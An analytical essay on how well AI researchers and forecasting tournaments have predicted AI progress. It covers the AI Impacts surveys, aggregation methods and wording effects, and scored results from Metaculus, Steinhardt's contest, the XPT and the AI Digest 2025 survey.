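*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, of whom 352 (21%) replied. Their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the next round, which went to authors from the same two conferences. In October 2023, AI Impacts invited authors from six conferences and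 journals, and 15% responded. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024, with a response rate of 10%, and published it in September 2026. Portfolio counts 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
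| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Over eight years, AI researchers' forecast of the time until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the forecast date moved 13 years earlier. AI Impacts also surveyed a broader pool of researchers in 2023, so part of the shift could reflect the change in respondents.

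All three revisions of the HLMI date moved it earlier. Forecasters who update rationally can't predict the direction of their next revision, so a long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that researchers were reacting too slowly to the evidence. Three revisions are too few to suggest this, because three random revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time, and one of these moved the date by only a year.

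These comparisons are also between different groups of people. Zhang and colleagues, however, resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in late 2019 and published the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The panel's 50% year for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the panel was small and the change was not statistically significant. Since even a 14-year shift among the same people may not reflect a real change of opinion, small differences between surveys, such as the one-year difference between the 2016 and 2022 results, deserve little attention.

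The full 2019 sample gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. This figure doesn't belong in the table because Zhang and colleagues asked about machines that can do "every or almost every" task, which is a less demanding standard. AI Impacts points out that they also changed many of the other questions.

### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of two versions of the timing questions. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents state the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years version, they state the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent provides three points, and the analyst fills in the rest to produce the published curves, which respondents never see.

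AI Impacts does this with a gamma distribution, a family of curves for waiting times. Its density at t years from now is:

f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k)

The parameter k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it along the time axis. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. F(t) is the curve's probability of arrival within t years. The analyst chooses k and θ to minimize the sum of (p − F(t))² over the person's three points.

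In 2023, the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions about HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. For a respondent who gave exactly those answers, a gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 fits closely, giving probabilities of 10.2%, 50% and 88.4% at those years.

Other answers fit badly, because a curve with two parameters can match any two points but usually not a third. Adamczewski found that in the worst cases the fitted curve passed through two points and missed the third by a wide margin. One respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. This cut the chance of a later date from one in ten to about one in 5,000, yet added only 0.01 to the sum of squared errors. Adamczewski then refitted all the answers with more flexible curves that pass through all three points. The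 combined forecast barely changed, so the gamma distribution has little effect on the group result, although it misrepresents some individual answers.

The last step is to average the fitted probabilities for each future year. In the 2023 survey, the average reached 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

The same individual curves can produce very different group forecasts, depending on how we combine them. Suppose Ines thinks HLMI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, while Omar thinks it is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 90 years from now. We could average their probabilities for each year, as AI Impacts does, or average the years they give for each probability (their quantiles).

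| | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within | Width of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 2 years | 10 years | 18 years | 16 years |
| Omar | 18 years | 50 years | 82 years | 64 years |
| Average of their years | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years | 40 years |
| Average of their probabilities | 4 years | 18 years | 74 years | 70 years |

The bottom row comes from averaging Ines's and Omar's probabilities at each horizon. Within four years, Ines gives 20% and Omar gives 0%, for an average of 10%. Within 18 years, they give 90% and 10%, which average 50%. Within 74 years, they give 100% and 80%, which average 90%. The resulting 80% interval is wider than either person's.

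Averaging years gives an interval whose width is the average of the two individual widths, however much Ines and Omar disagree about the date. Averaging probabilities counts their disagreement as uncertainty:

variance of the pooled forecast = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

For Ines and Omar, the variance is about 283 + 400 = 683, which gives a standard deviation of 26 years. Averaging the years instead gives a standard deviation of only 14 years.

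The wider interval is reasonable if one of them may be right and we can't tell which, while the narrower one makes more sense if both are giving noisy reports of the same evidence. The survey doesn't show which assumption is closer to the truth, and the choice also moves the median from 18 years to 30.

Averaging years fails on real answers because a few respondents give enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 10% chance of full automation was about 500,000 years, while the median was 40. Some statisticians prefer to average odds geometrically, which gives more weight to very small probabilities. Forecasts of 0.1% and 10% have an ordinary average of 5.05% but a geometric average of about 1%. That method also fails on the survey data, because many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100% in any given year, and even one such curve pulls the group's average to that extreme.

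Adamczewski therefore tried the median of the individual curves, which is the same whether taken over probabilities or over years. In every case he plotted, it produced a more confident forecast than averaging probabilities. He also merged the answers on HLMI with those on full automation of labour. His version of the 2023 forecast reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. Compared with the original forecast from the same survey, the range from 20% to 80% is 55 years wide instead of 79, and the 50% year is 26 years later. He has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, so his result is better evidence of how much the forecast depends on the method than of when HLMI will arrive.

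The 95% band in the published graphs shows the sampling uncertainty in the average curve, and it is narrow because the sample is large. It is easy to mistake for a prediction interval, and the researchers disagree far more than its width might suggest. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of them gave full automation of tasks or occupations less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

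### The wording of the question

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to become 50% likely gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. AI Impacts pools both groups, so its 50% year of 2047 falls between their answers.

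The same thing happens with narrower questions. When asked for the probability that AI could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. Among those asked instead for the year when the probability would reach 50%, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecasts even more. Full automation of labour is defined like HLMI, but for every occupation instead of every task. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so full automation should arrive before HLMI or at about the same time. Respondents in all four surveys put it much later, by 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. The 2023 forecast for full automation doesn't reach an 80% probability until 2843.

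Other differences between the questions may explain part of this gap. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the question about full automation comes after several about particular jobs. Thinking about surgeons and truck drivers first may remind respondents of obstacles that they don't think of when asked about "every task". According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

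Random assignment means the groups should have had nearly the same beliefs before they read the questions. Someone with a settled probability distribution for HLMI would give points on the same curve whether the question supplied the years or the probabilities. The gap between the groups suggests that many respondents have no such distribution and work out an answer when they see the question. Adamczewski allows that a purist might therefore call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". A milder reading is that respondents have a vague sense of the timing, consistent with many different curves, and the wording influences which curve their answers follow.

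It is hard to say whether AI researchers are calibrated about HLMI because their forecasts depend on how the question is worded. A typical respondent gives it a 50% chance within 20 years under one wording and 30% under the other, and no record of outcomes could match both. Any assessment of calibration would therefore reflect the questionnaire as well as the researchers.

A larger sample can't remove the gap between the two framings. The 2023 survey had 1,714 responses about HLMI, or about 860 for each version of the question. If the stated probabilities had a standard deviation of around 30 percentage points, the sampling error in each group's average would be about one point, while the gap between the two framings was about 20 points.

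Comparisons between surveys are more reliable, because any wording bias that stays constant cancels out. The forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation both moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024, which is fairly good evidence that researchers came to expect these milestones sooner. From 2016 to 2022, the date for full automation had moved 26 years later, while the date for HLMI had hardly changed.

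Articles that cite the survey rarely mention this disagreement. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for either measure. Six of the seven gave only the HLMI date, which is earlier than the date for full automation, and one gave both.

### Milestones that can be checked

The surveys also ask when AI will reach narrower milestones, and some of the forecast dates have arrived. In 2016, respondents gave 20 of 32 milestones at least a 50% chance of happening within ten years. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, they gave AI a 50% chance of being able to translate languages by 2024, write high-school essays by 2026 and drive a truck by 2027.

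Language models were writing competent high-school essays by 2023, seven years into a forecast with a median of ten. Arriving about three years before the median is unremarkable. The translation forecast is harder to score because a system may beat an amateur on a news article and lose to a professional on a novel. Truck driving is also hard to score because performance depends on the road and the weather, and definitions differ in how much human help they allow.

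Later milestones are also hard to score. The 2023 respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of building a payment-processing website and of fine-tuning a language model by 2028. To score these forecasts, someone would have to decide how reliable and secure the website must be and how often the AI must succeed.

The most dramatic miss may be in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent in the fourth survey expected AI to solve a major unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The result had not been formally validated as of late October 2026, and Todd notes that validation could take several years. He also credits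 AI with solving hundreds of other open problems by October, citing The Economist's coverage of OpenAI's claims.

An earlier candidate came in May 2026. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) recounts OpenAI's announcement that its model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The conjecture is not a Millennium problem, so whether disproving it meets the survey's milestone depends on how similar to a Millennium problem an achievement needs to be.

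A forecasting question with stricter criteria could resolve long after the survey's milestone is reached. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. By mid-2026 its median was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030, though only 17 people had made a forecast. If the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, AI may have reached the survey's milestone in 2026. The Metaculus question could still stay open through years of peer review, or it could resolve on a different proof if the AI had too much human help with this one.

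If mathematicians confirm the solution, we can't judge from the survey's median alone how surprised the respondents should be, because that depends on how much probability they gave to the first two years. If the chance of success had been the same in every year the problem remained unsolved, a median of 30 years would imply a 4% chance of success within 21 months. An outcome that early would count against the forecast, but someone who makes many forecasts should expect a few such surprises. If 32 milestones each had that same 4% chance, an average of 1.3 would be reached this early even with perfectly calibrated forecasts.

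Choosing the mathematics milestone because it was in the news therefore exaggerates the researchers' errors. A fair review would assess every milestone on the original list as of a single date and decide whether each vague one had been met.

Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) can hardly be scored yet. The 2016 respondents gave it only a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so they expected that it would not exist by then.

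### Who responds, and how well they forecast

At a response rate of 10%, a survey misses the views of 90% of the researchers invited. If their average probability of HLMI by some year were ten points lower than the respondents', the survey would overstate the average for the whole group by nine points. AI Impacts argues in its methods *FAQ* that its response rates are normal for a survey of this size. It cites a review of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was about 10%.

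AI Impacts also tried to limit the bias by writing to every author it could reach, paying people to respond, and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023, about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people quit because they disliked the questions. Respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else. This is some evidence that the bias didn't distort the survey's risk estimates, but it doesn't show whether the bias affected the forecast dates.

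The evidence is mixed on whether the makeup of the sample makes the dates too early or too late. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Portfolio adds that the 2024 survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. If these researchers share their employers' optimism about progress, having too few of them also makes the survey's dates too late. But Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like this may attract researchers unusually optimistic about the field's potential.

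Inexperience with probabilities is probably a bigger problem than non-response. In the fixed-years version of the 2023 survey, the median probability of full automation within ten years was 0%, so at least half of those respondents ruled it out completely. They would receive an infinite penalty under the log score if they were wrong. More than a quarter of those asked were also 100% certain that AI would be able to replace retail salespeople by 2073. An experienced forecaster would seldom be that certain about technology 50 years away.

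Forecasters improve when they find out how their earlier predictions turned out, but most people who take part in one round of the survey don't take part in the next, so repeating it doesn't give them the practice they lack. Older predictions aren't encouraging either. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 past predictions about AI timelines and found that the experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts.

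Those predictions were mostly informal, whereas AI Impacts asks a whole population of researchers the same defined questions and records their uncertainty as well as their best guess. This makes changes in opinion much easier to measure, but it doesn't improve the respondents' knowledge of the future. AI Impacts doesn't claim otherwise, and advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

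## Forecasting tournaments with known outcomes

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions and the organisers score their answers once the outcomes are known, often with prizes for accuracy. Three tournaments that began between 2019 and 2022 have enough resolved questions about AI to make the forecasts' accuracy worth checking. Forecasters in all three underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, but they often expected too much on other subjects.

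### Metaculus's AI questions

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, which offered prize money. The questions had horizons of six months to more than six years, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the site's weighted forecast at the time each question closed. This forecast gives more influence to members with better records.

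Prieto recorded the percentile of the predicted distribution at which each outcome fell. If forecasts are calibrated, outcomes should be equally likely to fall at any percentile, but too many fall at high percentiles when forecasters underestimate progress. He found no evidence of bias in the 69 questions taken together, but the results differed by category.

| Category | Example | Forecasters' error |
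|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a text or image test | Expected too little progress |
| Computing power | Total capacity of the 500 largest supercomputers | Expected too much |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a subfield | Expected too much |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Expected slightly too much, but within chance |

The opposite errors roughly cancelled in the pooled result. The pooled test was also weak, because with 69 independent outcomes it detects miscalibration only if the share of outcomes below some percentile differs from the expected share by at least about 16 percentage points.

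Benchmarks could have improved quickly while AI's effect on the wider world lagged, but Prieto doubts that the other categories measure that effect well. The largest supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the top machines have no graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. The number of new papers in a six-month period may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

The forecasts that overestimated progress were also too confident. Their outcomes were more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With calibrated forecasts, outcomes would be four times as likely to fall between the 10th and the 50th as below the 10th.

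Prieto measured accuracy with a version of the log score in which higher is better and a uniform distribution over the question's range earns zero. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.701, and about 70% of them scored above zero. The average for all resolved questions of this type on Metaculus was 2.17, so the crowd did much worse than usual despite the prizes. Accuracy did not decline with the time between a question's closing and its resolution, or improve with the number of forecasters.

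Metaculus gave a more favourable account when it analysed all 152 resolved AI questions on its site in reply to a critic who had called its performance close to chance. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the weighted forecast had a Brier score of 0.182 and the median of members' forecasts scored 0.207. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On the 88 questions about quantities, the weighted forecast had an average CRPS of 0.103 and the median had 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a uniform distribution.

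These forecasts were clearly better than chance, but the baselines were easy to beat. If 30% of the yes-or-no questions had resolved "yes", always answering 30% would have scored 0.21, about as well as the members' median. The 64 questions were also too few to establish whether the crowd was calibrated. In Metaculus's simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd giving the same probabilities scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

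An earlier review, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, looked for bias in 64 AI questions in 2021. It found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected too much progress, the reverse of Prieto's result for benchmarks.

### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score that any AI system would achieve on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, or about $80 per person over the four years. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the outcomes.

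| Benchmark | Subject | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The record score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many forecasters thought a score above 20% by June 2022 was extremely unlikely. They expected 52% by June 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. Models reached roughly that score about three years early.

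Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question resolved. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The timing of one research group's publication can therefore make a forecast of a single year's record look badly wrong in either direction.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The prizes were small, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said he had not reached that limit on MATH. He was 90% sure the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even with a more flexible interface, although he thought the interface might have made the difference on MMLU. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500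 to predict the MATH record for 2026, with no limit on the width of the distribution. The 2022 result was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

The second round went better for some forecasters. By June 2023 the MATH record was 69.6%, and GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that these results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his own July 2022 forecasts, and that the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters predicted MATH well, but the MMLU result was far outside their distribution. Their median for MMLU was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt estimated at the time that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

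*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the second round as another underestimate, which is too broad because Steinhardt and Metaculus did well. It also repeats Steinhardt's claim that AI experts had underestimated progress even more than forecasters had. He based that claim on informal conversations, and he became more optimistic about experts in 2023 after comparing formal forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Those forecasts were for 2024, so he checked them against Metaculus's newer forecast for the same year. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU record would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'.

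### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type, and finally joined mixed teams and revised their forecasts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the organisers rewarded accuracy and explanations that helped others forecast better. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

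*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that specialists remained more pessimistic than superforecasters about long-run threats, especially AI, and that neither group persuaded the other much in four months of discussion.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts, and the last row refers to the gold-medal performance AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

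| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of these outcomes a higher probability than the superforecasters did. How much this difference matters on the Olympiad question depends on the score.

| Forecast for Olympiad gold | Brier, gold | Log, gold | Brier, no gold | Log, no gold |
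|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| Domain experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 | 0.0074 | 0.09 |

The experts had the lower, and therefore better, score on both measures because they gave the outcome 3.7 times as much probability. As with the earlier forecasts of 2% and 9%, both groups did badly, and the gap between them is clearer in the log score.

### How the two groups tied

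Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found no statistically significant difference between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament, which were 0.18 standard deviations apart. If accuracy scores are normally distributed, that gap is about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile.

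The experts' advantage on AI could disappear in the total score because many of the other questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and lower probabilities score slightly better on those. For example, if both groups repeated their Olympiad forecasts on a series of questions that all resolved "no", the superforecasters would make up their loss on the gold medal question after about 20 questions under the log score, or 17 under the Brier score.

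The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes a year and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts in both fields expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI and climate experts were different people, so this pattern may reflect how specialists view their own fields more than any individual's optimism. Either way, the two groups' tie over 38 questions on mixed topics is a poor guide to which group to trust about AI.

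### Simple baselines and the gain from a median

Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But FRI found that individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

FRI's explanation is that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. When events are rare, even a perfect forecaster can lose to a crude rule that predicts no change. Suppose 20 independent events each have a 5% chance of happening. A calibrated forecaster gives each a 5% probability, while the rule gives each 0%. There is a 36% chance that none happens, in which case the rule gets a perfect score. If exactly one happens, the forecaster has a slightly better Brier score (0.0475 versus 0.05), and the rule's log score is infinitely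 bad.

When a quantity changes slowly, forecasters lose to the rules by predicting changes that don't happen, as many did for carbon capture. The rules are less useful for AI, because a forecast of no change is always too low on a benchmark whose record rises every year. The Metaculus crowd beat its baseline and the XPT participants lost to theirs, but this doesn't show that the crowd forecast better, because FRI's baselines were much harder to beat than the uniform distributions Metaculus used.

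Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with a typical individual. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend. For the average of a group's forecasts, a simple identity shows where such a gain comes from:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of their average + variance of their forecasts

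Suppose three people predict a score of 60%, 70% and 80%, and the result is 85%. Their squared errors average 292, while the squared error of their average forecast is 225. The difference of 67 is the variance of the three forecasts. Averaging removed the errors that differed between people but left the 15-point underestimate they shared. A median works much like an average here, so it can do little to correct the error when nearly everyone underestimates AI progress.

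### Weighting forecasters by their record

If some forecasters are consistently more accurate, giving them more weight should improve the combined forecast. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* supports this for ordinary tournaments. Psychological traits helped predict accuracy when forecasters had few past results, but past performance became the better predictor as results accumulated. The researchers could use these predictions to weight a crowd's forecasts.

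The XPT gives little reason to expect the same method to settle disagreements about the long run. FRI compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with the risks they expected by 2100, including risks from AI. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Giving the accurate forecasters more weight would therefore leave the group's estimates of long-run risk roughly unchanged.

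This doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for long-run forecasting, because nobody yet knows who is right about 2100. A real relationship between accuracy and risk beliefs could also have gone unnoticed. With 169 people, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, so a true value of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from zero. A score based on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, which biases the correlation towards zero.

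The questions may also have been poorly suited to showing which side was right. Karger and colleagues found that participants most concerned about AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If the two sides made similar forecasts for the first three years, the outcomes from those years cannot show whose eighty-year forecasts are right.

Weighting by results on AI alone would give the experts more weight, but it would rest on very few outcomes. The Olympiad result favours them by a likelihood ratio of 3.7, which would raise their weight from 50% to 79% if the two groups started equal. One XPT question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Equal weights give a combined forecast of 5%, and the revised weights, which depend on a single medal, give 7.3%.

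### A systematic bias or one surprise

The three tournaments could show that forecasters persistently underestimate AI, or only that they did so once, on a few related questions, when language models suddenly improved.

Forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen, carbon capture and supercomputers, and slightly overestimated AI systems' resistance to altered images. These results don't fit a general bias against technological progress. The underestimates were mainly on benchmarks, and the largest were on tests of language models.

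These tests are closely related. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the XPT, and a better language model can raise scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. This overlap affects how much the four XPT results count against the forecasters. The estimates below treat each percentage as the chance that a group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one or, for the medal, at least as early. If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do as badly as the superforecasters less than 1% of the time, and as badly as the experts about 13% of the time. These figures come from Fisher's method, which compares the product of the four probabilities with the products that chance would give. If all four outcomes came from the same surprise, they would amount to one unremarkable event, to which the superforecasters gave about 10% and the experts about 25%.

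The medal is weaker evidence of underlying progress than its 2.3% forecast probability suggests. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. With a slightly different set of problems, the systems might not have won gold that year. The result still counts against the forecasters' score, since their probabilities should have allowed for an easy set.

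Some of the errors are harder to attribute to a single surprise. Hypermind's second forecast for MMLU was too low even for methods that already existed, although the first year's results had already shown how quickly scores could rise. Prieto also saw no common cause behind the largest misses in the Metaculus tournament, which included both text and image benchmarks.

The XPT participants may also have underestimated how fast spending on the largest training runs, a driver of AI progress, would grow. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, superforecasters expected annual growth of about 6% to 11% and experts 6% to 20%, while Epoch AI's estimates ranged from 34% to 91%. The experts here include specialists in other fields, and Epoch AI's figures are also estimates. But someone who expects spending to grow that slowly will tend to keep underestimating every benchmark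 that improves with larger models.

The results therefore support the fairly narrow claim that many forecasters in 2021 and 2022 gave too little probability to rapid improvement in language models. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd succeeded in the second round, which shows that people could correct this error within a year.

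## Yearly surveys and standing panels since 2025

Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd had adjusted to faster benchmark progress by 2023. Two later projects give some idea of whether other forecasters have too. AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, runs a yearly survey on where AI will stand at the end of December. LEAP, the standing panel, sends its members new questions roughly every month.

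### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest recruited 421 people around the end of 2024, mostly through X and its newsletter, and Epoch AI compared their forecasts with the outcomes a year later. For each question, a little over a third of the respondents also gave a usable 80% interval. The last column of the table shows how many of those intervals contained the outcome.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Coverage of 80% intervals |
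|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
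| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the model's starting code and 1 matches a human expert. The starting values for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include results from OpenAI's o3, which appeared while the survey was open. Before o3, the record on FrontierMath was 2%.

The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but the FrontierMath result was partly luck. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3 had already beaten the median of the earlier forecasts by the end of 2024, a year before the deadline. According to Epoch AI, people who answered before o3 were about 30 percentage points too low, and people who answered after it were about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% fell between the two groups. The later respondents had also started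 from OpenAI's figure for o3, but Epoch AI never measured o3 above 18.7%. The Epoch AI researcher who wrote the review made a similar mistake in May 2025, when he expected the record to end the year clearly above 50%.

Respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Some argued that AI companies work especially hard on this benchmark, and others that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound and is unsure why the record stopped at 81%, since the models it has tested have collectively solved 87% of the problems.

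The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Few respondents extrapolated the existing trend in their written explanations, and many thought companies would avoid reporting a high score because it would suggest their models were dangerous.

The way AI Digest resolved these questions also introduced some error. The RE-Bench outcome covers five of the seven tasks and comes from Gemini 3 Pro, so an untested model might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publishing its review, and the coverage figure for that row may still refer to the lower value.

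### Why revenue was harder to forecast

The median revenue forecast was 47% too low. Part of the error came from the starting value that AI Digest supplied, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $6.4 billion a year. Many respondents seem to have multiplied the figure they were given by an expected growth rate.

The median forecast was 3.4 times the supplied starting value, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The outcome was 1.9 times the forecast. The old starting value accounts for a factor of 1.36 and faster growth than expected for a factor of 1.40, so by this calculation the two mistakes were about equally important. Epoch AI puts more weight on growth, because revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year and even the higher growth rates in the written explanations were only about threefold.

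Forecasters also had less information about revenue than about benchmarks, which have a longer record of frequent measurements and usually a maximum score that limits how far a forecast can fall below the result. The contrast is smaller when measured by the share of the actual improvement that respondents expected. They expected 44% of the growth in revenue and 57% of the rise on Cybench, compared with 74% on OSWorld and more than 90% on RE-Bench and FrontierMath.

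Even for revenue, about 58% of the stated intervals contained the outcome, which is well short of 80% but much better than the median alone suggests. Across all seven questions, about 77% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome. This looks like good calibration, but it comes from only seven outcomes, and the five benchmark results depend on many of the same models. The people who chose to give intervals may also have been more careful than those who didn't.

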